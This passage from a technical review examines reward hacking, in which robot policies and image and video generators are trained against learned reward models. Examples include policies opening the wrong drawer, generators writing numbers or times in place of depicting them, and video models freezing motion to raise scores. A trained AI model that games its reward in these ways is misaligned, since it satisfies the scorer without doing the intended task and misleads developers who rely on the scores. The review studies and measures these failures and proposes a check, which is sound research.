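Neither larger policy changes nor the choice of a 20 mm threshold explains the extra wrong-object failures. Policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy, in KL distance, as those trained on the ground truth. With any threshold from 5 to 50 mm, Robometer produced 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures.

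### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 robot arm facing a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 120 of each reward's policies, in random order within each round.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
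| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, while the three ground-truth policies each did so in 3 to 5. The difference is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly certain that the Robometer policies make this error more often, but not how much more often. Robometer's gain in success is even less certain, at 6.7 points with a margin of error of 9.2.

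The researchers also had Robometer score videos of the starting policy's 120 real trials. Wrong-object failures averaged .59, successes .34 and other failures .01. The first two averages come from only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, but they show that the scoring error also occurs on real videos.

### Changing the drawer in the instruction

Robometer might score the wrong drawer highly because its scores don't depend on the instruction at all. To test this, Luo and colleagues had Robometer rescore 3,584 recorded attempts using the same frames but different instructions.

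| Instruction | Score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Score when the robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| Open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | .761 | .641 |
| Pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

Robometer does use the instruction, since its scores collapse when the instruction is to pick up a cup. But when the instruction names the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still score higher than the other attempts. Their average score even rises, from .679 to .747, although they opened the wrong drawer.

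The two columns form a minimal pair, with the same cabinet and the same action applied to a different drawer. Robometer detects that a drawer is opening but does not bind the action to the drawer named in the instruction. The failure also involves a spatial relation, since "middle" and "top" identify a drawer by its position among the others. RoboReward-8B fails the same test. With the top drawer as the target, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 when the robot had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 when it had opened the top one.

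Under the original instruction, the middle drawer, which is the correct one, scores slightly higher than the upper drawer, .679 against .619. The gap in favour of the middle drawer is even wider under the top-drawer instruction, so the preference must come mostly from something other than binding. One possibility is that the upper drawer was already partly open, so pulling it further changes the picture less.

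These results are compatible with a test that Liang and colleagues ran on Robometer. They scored successful videos against the correct instructions and against instructions for other tasks, and Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs better than the other reward models did. They drew the tasks at random, so most mismatches in such a test resemble the drawer video paired with the cup instruction, and a reward model can do well without telling two drawers apart.

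Scoring each attempt twice and subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" does not cancel the error. The average difference is $.679 - .747 = -.068$ for correct attempts and $.619 - .602 = +.017$ for attempts on the top drawer, so attempts on the wrong drawer score higher. The AUROC of this difference for successes against wrong-object failures is .19, far below chance. Subtraction helps only if naming the top drawer raises the score of attempts on that drawer, and here it lowered the score slightly.

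The scoring error also affects the Robometer recipe, in which the robot loses a point at every time step, partly offset by the predicted progress, and the attempt ends once the success probability exceeds .6. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to 4,464 drawer attempts from the constrained experiments. It marked 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of real successes and 2% of other failures as successful. On average it did so at step 236 of 300 for wrong-object failures and at step 295 for real successes, so opening the wrong drawer also spared the robot the penalty for many time steps.

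### Predicting which layout goes wrong

In the stacking task, the researchers could make predictions before they trained anything. Half of the policy's 48 demonstrations stacked the red cube and half stacked the decoy, so imitation did little to make it favour the cube named in the instruction. It chose mainly by position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in what the researchers call the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes.

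Robometer's scores for the starting policy's stacks also depended more on position than on the cube:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Taking a cube from the second position raised the score by at least .15, while choosing the correct cube raised it by at most .06. Training should therefore push the policy towards the second position, whichever cube is there. Colour mattered much more when the decoy was blue. Blue stacks scored only .12 from the first position and .17 from the second.

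Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three layouts and then trained three policies per layout on Robometer:

1. The red cube is in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second. They predicted more wrong-object stacks, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%.
2. The same two cubes swap places. They predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to 0%.
3. The red cube is in the first position, and the decoy in the second is sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. They again predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to 0%.

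The last prediction is the least obvious, because near-red stacks from the second position still outscore red stacks from the first. But the policy has the same position preference with either decoy, and the low scores for blue make the second position worse on average. The share of stacks made with the correct cube rose by about 50 percentage points for both decoys, whereas analysing each decoy separately would have predicted a shift towards the near-red cube.

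Training on the ground truth removed wrong-object stacks in all three layouts. With Robometer, success reached 88% in the layout with the swapped cubes and 84% in the one with mixed decoys. Success in those two layouts depended on the red cube lying in the favoured position, and exchanging the two cubes before training was enough to produce the 69% failure rate. A developer who tested only those two layouts would have missed this problem and judged the reward model excellent.

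The stacking result is weaker evidence about binding than the drawer result, because a model could simply fail to distinguish the two shades of red. The constrained experiments include a cleaner case of colour, in which the decoy was plainly blue. They also used LIV, a model that scores a single image by its similarity to the instruction, much as CLIP does. With LIV, wrong-object stacks rose and successes fell in all four training runs. In one run, blue stacks rose from 21 to 46 out of 64 attempts and correct stacks fell from 20 to 6. Training the same selector on the ground truth produced 63 correct stacks, but the average LIV score fell. LIV therefore rewarded the policy for putting the blue cube on the block when the instruction specified the red one.

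### A check before training

The stacking predictions needed only the starting policy's attempts and their scores. Luo and colleagues turned this into a general check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model under consideration.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

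On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average of all attempts. In stacking, it mainly replaces a correct stack, so it is compared with correct stacks. The check used 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, about a tenth or less of one training run. A simulator can label the attempts, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos.

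| Task and starting point | Reward | Wrong-object score | Score of competing attempts | Flagged | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, earlier reward training | Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
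| Stacking, red first, near-red decoy | Robometer | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, red second, near-red decoy | Robometer | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red first, both decoys | Robometer | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |

Two further studies used a modified Robometer reward that the check did not flag, and that reward produced no more wrong-object failures than the ground truth did. All nine of the check's predictions were therefore correct. The researchers made seven of them before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability.

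The check's record depends on comparing the right outcomes. If the researchers had compared wrong-object stacks with all stacking attempts, which averaged between .30 and .34, they would have flagged all three layouts and been wrong about two. If they had compared wrong-object failures with successes on the drawer task, they would have missed the Robometer problem in the first row, because successes scored .64. Anyone using the check on a new task first has to find out which outcomes the policy trades off against each other. For stacking, the researchers did this by swapping the cubes and watching what the policy did.

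A wider margin also doesn't mean a larger increase in wrong-object failures. These failures scored .29 above the average under Robometer and .07 above it under its recipe, but training raised them by about 11 points in both cases. The two rewards spread their scores differently, but the training algorithm largely evens out such differences because it standardises each decision's advantage (an estimate of how much better the decision turned out than expected). The check is therefore best read as a warning that wrong-object failures may rise, rather than as an estimate of how much.

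### How general the result is

In the constrained experiments, wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of 29 settings. A setting is one drawer run, or one stacking run tested with one decoy colour.

| Task | Reward | Settings with a clear rise |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 5 of 5 |
| Drawer | LIV | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy | Robometer | 2 of 5 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy | LIV | 0 of 4 |
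| Stacking, blue decoy | Robometer | 0 of 5 |
| Stacking, blue decoy | LIV | 4 of 4 |

The problem evidently depends on the combination of reward model, task and distractor, and it can be severe. In one drawer run with Robometer, the selector's wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and its successes fell from 12 to 4. A selector trained on the ground truth reached 54 successes with the same 24 noise sequences, so the policy could open the middle drawer. The researchers chose the tasks and distractors, so the figure of 11 in 29 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

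The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the physical arm trials cover only the drawer task. The tasks also make it easy to act on the wrong object. The upper drawer begins partly open, half of the stacking demonstrations use the decoy, and the starting policies already act on the wrong object in 14% to 20% of attempts. Optimization would have much less of this behavior to amplify if the starting policy almost never acted on the wrong object.

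Some starting policies outside these two tasks do have this weakness, though. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark of robot instruction-following, examined 18 cases in which the general-purpose policy $\pi_{0.5}$ failed to reach the named object. In 15 of them, the policy lifted a distractor that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction asked for a yellow lemon. The policy made these binding errors before any reward model was involved, and a reward model that also confused such objects would have many of these errors to reinforce.

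### Why reward accuracy can still predict success

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. They conclude that accuracy on recorded attempts is an effective guide to how well reinforcement learning will work.

Both findings can be true because Lee and colleagues measured performance as the success rate, which also rose in the main drawer experiments. A reward model that reliably scores progress above no progress will be accurate overall and will teach a policy to make progress. On the drawer task, learning to make progress increased both successes and skilful attempts on the wrong drawer. The tasks used to measure the correlation had no such distractor, so they could show only the increase in success.

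The drawer results suggest that a better reward model could still leave the robot acting on the wrong object. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and training on RoboReward-8B raised it by 5.9, so a developer comparing success rates would choose Robometer, though the margins of error are wide enough that the difference may be partly chance. Wrong-object failures rose by about 11 points with either model, which the developer could not have seen from the success rates.

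## Exploits in image generation

In the drawer experiment, researchers could count wrong-object failures from the simulator's record. Image generators have no such record, so it is harder to confirm that a generator has exploited the reward model's failure to detect relations or attribute binding.

### How a generator learns from scores

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as an action so that the generator can be trained by reinforcement learning.

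Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, extended the idea to flow matching models, the kind that now dominates image generation. Their training repeats four steps:

1. The generator receives a prompt and draws a group of pictures, 24 in their experiments.
2. The reward model scores each picture.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the steps that led to below-average ones less likely, subject to a KL penalty.

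The comparison in the third step is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r(x_i,c) - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation. A flow matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the picture, so Liu and colleagues added fresh noise along the way to give the algorithm alternatives to compare. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

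Dividing by $s$ means that only relative differences within a group matter. If half the pictures score .60 and half score .61, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A reward model that scores pictures with swapped colours slightly higher can therefore train the generator as strongly as one that scores them much higher, provided nothing else about the pictures affects the score. If every picture in a group gets the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that group.

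Most rewards come from human-preference scorers such as HPS and PickScore, question-answering models, or object detectors, which locate the objects that the prompt names. Preference scorers seem the least sensitive to binding. In *ORCA* (2026), several training methods differed on a detector-based test of composition but hardly at all in PickScore or CLIP similarity.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

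An early exploit involved counting. In 2023, Black and colleagues trained an image generator using LLaVA, one of the first generative vision-language models. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", combined 45 animals with three activities. After training, the pictures matched the prompts much better, even for some prompts that the original generator had never drawn correctly, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic.

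For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator fooled LLaVA by drawing text that loosely resembled the right number, according to the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. The reward depended on a number appearing in LLaVA's description, but nothing checked that this number was the number of animals in the image.

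The project page doesn't give a rate for this behaviour, and Black and colleagues left overoptimization to future work. The example shows that the exploit is possible, but not how common it was.

Two years later, *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) reported a similar shortcut. The prompt asked for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, and a vision-language model judged whether the image matched. The highest-scoring image had "4:45" written on the clock face. The correct answer depends on a relation, the position of the hands on the dial, but the model accepted the written time instead. This exploit came from searching for high-scoring images without training the generator, but a policy trained on the same reward could learn it too.

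### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues compared several rewards directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 billion parameters, on the same prompts for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
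- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The researchers tracked eight scores during training, and each run mostly improved the scores that resembled its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score, but compositional correctness and agreement with the prompt clearly fell. Shortly after step 1,200, the scores in this run began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM raised compositional correctness and prompt agreement, but human-preference, aesthetic and picture-quality scores worsened. The mixed reward gave steadier but more moderate gains, and its pictures were still oversaturated because mixing rewards doesn't remove their individual biases.

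The fall in compositional correctness fits with HPS's poor results on minimal pairs, but it doesn't prove that the generator learned to swap colours or positions. Compositional scores can also fall because objects are missing or badly drawn, and HPS training produced garish pictures with poorly formed objects. Results were mixed on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge, in which GPT-4o rates how consistent each picture is with its prompt. HPS training raised this rating from .242 to .296 for the 1-billion-parameter generator and lowered it from .434 to .416 for a 7-billion-parameter version.

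All four rewards also produced structural artefacts. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Some of these faults overlap with composition, since a duplicated object can make a count wrong and a bear's head on a person is a part attached to the wrong body. But most, such as the warped rackets, aren't evidence that the rewards miss compositional errors.

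To test whether the rewards penalise such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artefacts and the other to contain them. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half right.

| Reward | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (picture quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
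| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (picture quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and ORM have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS never gave two paired pictures the same score, but it scored the flawed one higher in nearly half the pairs. ORM tied on 149 pairs and scored the clean picture higher in 39 of the other 53. During training, HPS would therefore reinforce many flawed pictures over clean ones, whereas ORM would usually reinforce both equally.

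Reward models also disagree about relations in some examples. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both pictures full marks and ORM gave both zero, so at least one of the models was wrong. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave the flawed picture 1.0 and the clean one 0.60.

### Paying for clean pictures

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is

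$$\frac{P(\text{"no"})}{P(\text{"yes"})+P(\text{"no"})}$$

The researchers tuned the question they gave the model without changing the model itself. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question in response to mistakes on a small set of about 200 labelled pictures. One tuned version tells the model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy was therefore measured on the kind of fault it was tuned to find, while the other rewards had different purposes.

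Adding ArtifactReward to training raised GPT-4o's realism ratings on WISE in every setting. T2I-R1, in the bottom row, is an existing training recipe that combines several rewards.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .355 | | .547 | |
| HPS | .452 | .576 | .475 | .661 |
| Grounding DINO | .410 | .555 | .517 | .630 |
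| ORM | .475 | .560 | .580 | .636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | .481 | .577 | .570 | .647 |
| T2I-R1 | .495 | .558 | .593 | .645 |

Although Hong and colleagues found artefacts, training the smaller generator on any of the rewards made its pictures more realistic than the starting policy's, even without ArtifactReward. The larger generator gives clearer evidence of hacking, because training on HPS or Grounding DINO alone made its pictures less realistic. The realism ratings come from GPT-4o and would be more convincing if human ratings confirmed them.

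ArtifactReward doesn't fix composition errors. Its question is about the picture alone and leaves out the prompt, so a cleanly drawn blue cube on a red sphere would score well for the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere".

### Training on a test of composition

*GenEval* (2023) is a benchmark that explicitly checks composition. Its 553 prompts cover the presence, number, colour and position of objects. A detector finds each object, and separate checks determine its colour and its position relative to other objects, so a picture with swapped colours should fail. When the benchmark was released, its results matched human judgement on 83% of pictures, and on complex prompts they matched it more often than CLIP similarity did.

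Liu and colleagues used these checks as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that matched the test prompts. They also trained a version on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others.

| Task | Before | After | Before, new objects | After, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78% | 99% | 73% | 94% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% | 53% | 86% |
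| Position | 24% | 99% | 26% | 84% |
| Attribute binding | 52% | 86% | 47% | 77% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% | 64% | 90% |

The improvement on new objects is strong evidence that the generator didn't just memorise particular combinations. Training on two to four objects also raised its accuracy at drawing five or six from 13% to 48%.

Even this reward can temporarily reinforce binding errors, because it gives partial credit to pictures with the right number of objects even when the colours or positions are wrong. Suppose a group contains 4 correct pictures that score 1, 8 with swapped colours that score 0.5, and 12 with a missing object that score 0. The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the correct pictures have an advantage of +1.8 and the swapped ones +0.4, and training makes both more likely. Once the pictures with missing objects have disappeared, the swapped ones fall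 below the average and training starts to make them less likely.

GenEval also doesn't measure picture quality. Liu and colleagues' generator reached 95% on GenEval with or without a KL penalty, but its DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, quality held up but variety collapsed, and different starting noise produced almost identical pictures. Neither exploit depends on binding or relations.

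### Pictures the detector no longer recognises

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, an older collection of photographs. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) show an example where the detector found a dining table in a 2022 generator's picture but not in a 2025 generator's. They also collected 23,226 human annotations of pictures from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's scores.

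| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments grew with newer generators, reaching 17.7 percentage points, because GenEval increasingly rejected images that people accepted. Adding detail to the prompts before generation raised Gemini's score from human raters to 96.7%, which leaves little room for improvement.

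*EPIC* (2026) found the same problem when GPT-5.5 checked 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them did satisfy the prompt, including some for prompts that tested colour attribution, counting and position. Because the check covered only rejected pictures, it couldn't find pictures with swapped colours that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

Because of these false rejections, a generator can also raise its score in training by drawing objects in a way the detector recognises, even if people would already have accepted its pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium isn't among the eight generators, but the two most closely related models scored 5.4 and 7.4 points too low. If Medium's score was too low by a similar amount, about a fifth of its 32-point gain from training could come from pictures that were already correct.

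The rule for positions creates a similar incentive. GenEval compares the boxes that the detector draws around objects and limits how much they may overlap. Kamath and colleagues note that this limit would probably cause it to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. A generator could therefore score higher by moving objects further apart, without getting better at drawing one thing under another. Neither effect can plausibly explain most of the rise in position accuracy from 24% to 99%, but both exaggerate the improvement.

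### Whether the training teaches binding

Liu and colleagues also tested their generator on T2I-CompBench++, which has quite different objects and relations. Scores there run from 0 to 1.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position in two dimensions | .285 | .545 |
| Position in depth | .374 | .447 |
| Number of objects | .593 | .675 |
| Colour | .799 | .838 |
| Shape | .567 | .613 |
| Texture | .734 | .724 |
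| Non-spatial relations | .315 | .320 |

The generator improved most on two-dimensional positions, which made up the largest share of its training prompts. Binding improved a little for colour and shape but not for texture, which suggests that the generator learned particular kinds of binding rather than a general ability. The result for non-spatial relations is hard to interpret because all the generators scored in this category fall between .31 and .32. The benchmark also uses object detectors and image-text matching models, so a layout that suits one detector may raise scores on both tests.

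GenEval 2 is a harder test with a different judge, a vision-language model that answers a question about each "atom" (object, attribute, relation or count) in a prompt. Its 800 prompts contain 3 to 10 atoms each. People also marked every atom for a sample of the pictures. The best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be entirely correct, so the low score for whole prompts mostly reflects errors on individual atoms adding up. Those errors were concentrated in counting, spatial relations and actions such as chasing. Many attribute errors were binding errors, in which a property appeared on the wrong object.

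*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) used these prompts to test generators trained on the original GenEval, including one trained with Flow-GRPO. The trained generators did better than the base model when each generated one or a few images. Their lead shrank as the number of images grew and only the best-scoring one counted, and the base model eventually overtook them.

The result for single pictures is good evidence that training does more than raise the original detector's score. The result for many pictures suggests that training mainly makes good compositions more frequent, while losing some rare successes that the base model could still produce. The reversal could also arise because choosing the highest score from a large, varied set gives the base model more chances to produce a picture that the judge wrongly accepts. Only human ratings of the chosen pictures could rule that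 out.

Later work faces the same difficulty with GenEval 2 itself. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) keeps 50,000 training prompts separate from the 800 test prompts. *CAST* (2026) also separates training from test prompts but scores both with the same method and vision-language model. Separate prompts prevent memorisation, but a generator can still learn to exploit errors that the scoring model makes on every prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore has a second vision-language model, InternVL3.5-38B, answer the same questions. A gain that appears under both models is less likely to depend on one model's errors, although two such models can share a weakness.

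In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training with Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore made the images more attractive but lowered their quality. Training on a reward for correctly spelled text made them match the prompt better but look less attractive. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of spelling reward with a KL penalty, and their automatic quality score barely changed. People may notice damage that automatic scores miss, though the two teams may also have trained with different settings. The human ratings didn't cover training on GenEval, so they don't show whether people would confirm its gains in colour binding and position.

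### Which exploits involve composition

The table sorts the exploits by the weakness they depend on.

| Exploit | Reward | Weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a number instead of drawing that many animals | LLaVA's description | Counting | Reported examples, no rates |
| Writing a time on a clock face | Vision-language judge | Relation between hands and dial | One example, from search |
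| Less correct compositions | HPS | Possibly binding and relations | Automatic scores |
| Warped, duplicated or merged objects | All four of Hong and colleagues' settings | Mostly object structure, sometimes counting | Inspection of pictures, 202 test pairs |
| Oversaturated colours | HPS, alone or with a detector | Style | Inspection of pictures |
| Simple scenes with little variety | Grounding DINO or ORM | Style and variety | Inspection of pictures |
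| Nearly identical pictures | PickScore without a KL penalty | Variety | Inspection of pictures |
| Lower picture quality | GenEval without a KL penalty | Quality | Automatic scores |
| Less attractive pictures | Correctly spelled text | Style | Human ratings |

The two clearest cases involving counting or relations both rely on text written in the image. None of these studies shows that training made swapped colours or positions more common, which would be the image equivalent of the robot learning to open the wrong drawer. HPS would be a good reward model for testing this, since it does poorly on minimal pairs and compositional scores fell when Hong and colleagues used it as the training reward. Researchers could use Kamath and colleagues' human checklist to count swaps before and after training on HPS, then compare the change with the change when the same generator is trained on GenEval.

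## Exploits in video generation

A video prompt can describe things that no single picture can show. "The dog chases the cat" specifies which animal chases and which is chased. Other prompts specify the order of events, or a change in an object's colour partway through. A reward model usually has to check all this from a sample of the frames. The nine models that Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *IsoVRBench* take between 6 and 48 frames from an 81-frame clip.

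### One set of frames, two events

Suppose the prompt is "a red ball hits a blue ball", and the clip has three frames:

1. The red ball is on the left and the blue ball is at rest in the middle.
2. The balls touch.
3. The red ball is at rest in the middle and the blue ball has rolled off to the right.

When the clip is played backwards, the blue ball rolls in from the right, hits the red ball and stops, and the red ball rolls away to the left. Both versions look natural, but the actor and the target have swapped roles.

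Now take a judge that turns each frame $x_t$ into a feature vector $\phi(x_t)$ and averages the vectors:

$$f(x) = \frac{\phi(x_1)+\phi(x_2)+\phi(x_3)}{3} = \frac{\phi(x_3)+\phi(x_2)+\phi(x_1)}{3}$$

The two clips have the same average frame embedding, so they get the same score for every prompt. A better frame encoder doesn't help, because averaging discards the order of the frames.

A single frame of a chase usually shows which animal is behind, so a judge that averages frames can still score the chase correctly if $\phi$ records the animals' positions. But if $\phi$ records only a dog, a cat and running, the judge will give "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" the same score. Video judges can therefore fail in the same way as image judges, and they can also lose the order of events.

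### How video reward models produce a score

The simplest video rewards score frames individually with an image scorer such as PickScore and average the results. Most dedicated video reward models give the sampled frames to a vision-language model together, so the network at least has access to their order.

VideoReward, also called VideoAlign, is a common example of a vision-language reward model for video. It is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL that takes ten frames from a five-second clip. Its input includes a special marker each for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. A head gives a score at each marker, and the overall reward is the sum of the three scores. The model is trained on human comparisons between generated videos. Its loss allows for ties, according to *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training methods.

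These comparisons have a weakness similar to that of CLIP's training batches. Videos from different generators differ in many ways, so a model can often pick the preferred one without checking who did what. Li, He and colleagues correctly predicted 77.4% of people's choices on VideoGen-RewardBench from the names of the two generators alone, while VideoReward correctly predicted 73.2%.

### Sensitivity to order

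IsoVRBench avoids this problem by changing one thing about a video and keeping the rest the same. In one test, the researchers cut a clip into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. In another, they kept only 8 to 12 frames and showed each one until the next, which makes the motion stutter. They also generated videos from prompts with one attribute altered or removed, and used a smaller generator to make videos from the original prompts. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the original video. Random guessing would score 50%, and ties count as wrong.

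| Scorer | Segments shuffled | Frames held | One attribute changed | Smaller generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2% | 34.9% | 60.1% | 82.4% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 54.2% | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 64.7% | 71.4% | 85.5% |
| People | 100% | 93% | 98% | 98% |

Six of the nine reward models scored at or below chance on shuffled clips. With more frames, VideoReward improved to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 got worse. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026.

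The shuffled clips are also an imperfect test of event order, because rearranging segments creates sudden jumps that let a person or a model reject the clip without working out what happened first. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) argues that a proper test needs two plausible sequences with different correct answers. Most shuffled clips would not meet this standard, though the colliding balls would. The attribute test has a similar limit, because it changes a single attribute and never swaps the attributes of two objects. None of the eight tests in IsoVRBench swaps actor and target.

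Low accuracy on shuffled clips is still a bad sign, since a model that misses such obvious jumps is unlikely to detect a smooth reversal. High accuracy is harder to interpret. Li, He and colleagues trained two reward models on pairs made with the same eight changes, and the models' accuracy on shuffled clips from new prompts rose to 84.9% and 89.5%. The models may have learned to track events, or only to detect cuts.

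### Videos that stop moving

The best-documented exploit in video training is to remove the motion. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, trained a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, Wan2.1, using the image scorer HPSv3. The reward was the average score of the best 30% of frames. If $s_t$ is the score of frame $t$, then

$$r = \text{mean of the top 30\% of } s_t \;\le\; \max_t s_t$$

and a clip that repeats its best frame throughout reaches the maximum. Freezing a video on its best frame can therefore never lower this reward, and will usually raise it.

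The researchers measured motion with Dynamic Degree, a score based on optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. They compared three training algorithms.

| Training | HPSv3 reward | Dynamic Degree | VideoAlign motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

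The algorithms that raised the reward most also removed the most motion. VideoAlign's motion-quality score was highest for the videos that barely moved, so a developer checking that score would have concluded that motion had improved. When Fu and colleagues trained on the score directly, the amount of motion, measured by Dynamic Degree, fell again.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tested VideoReward on edited videos and three altered copies of each. One copy updated the picture only every second frame, one only every fourth frame, and one was completely frozen. VideoReward's motion-quality head scored one of the copies highest in 98% of cases, yet people preferred the original to the copy that updated every second frame in 96% of votes. The text-alignment head favoured a copy in only 22% of cases, so the problem was mainly in how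 VideoReward scored motion.

This seems to conflict with IsoVRBench, where VideoReward's motion head preferred the original to a stuttering copy 71.6% of the time. Differences between the videos may explain this. The edits came from older systems, and if their motion flickered, repeating frames would have removed some of the flicker. IsoVRBench used clips from the newer Wan2.2 and held each frame for much longer.

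Li, Gao and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to exploit the error during training. They fine-tuned a video editor on a composite reward for matching the text, preserving the source video and keeping neighbouring frames consistent. Motion fell by 61%, while the CLIP text-matching score rose by 0.05. With VideoScore as the reward, motion fell by 21%. On a second generator, the composite reward increased motion by 19% but VideoScore reduced it by 42%, so a reward's effect also depends on the model being trained.

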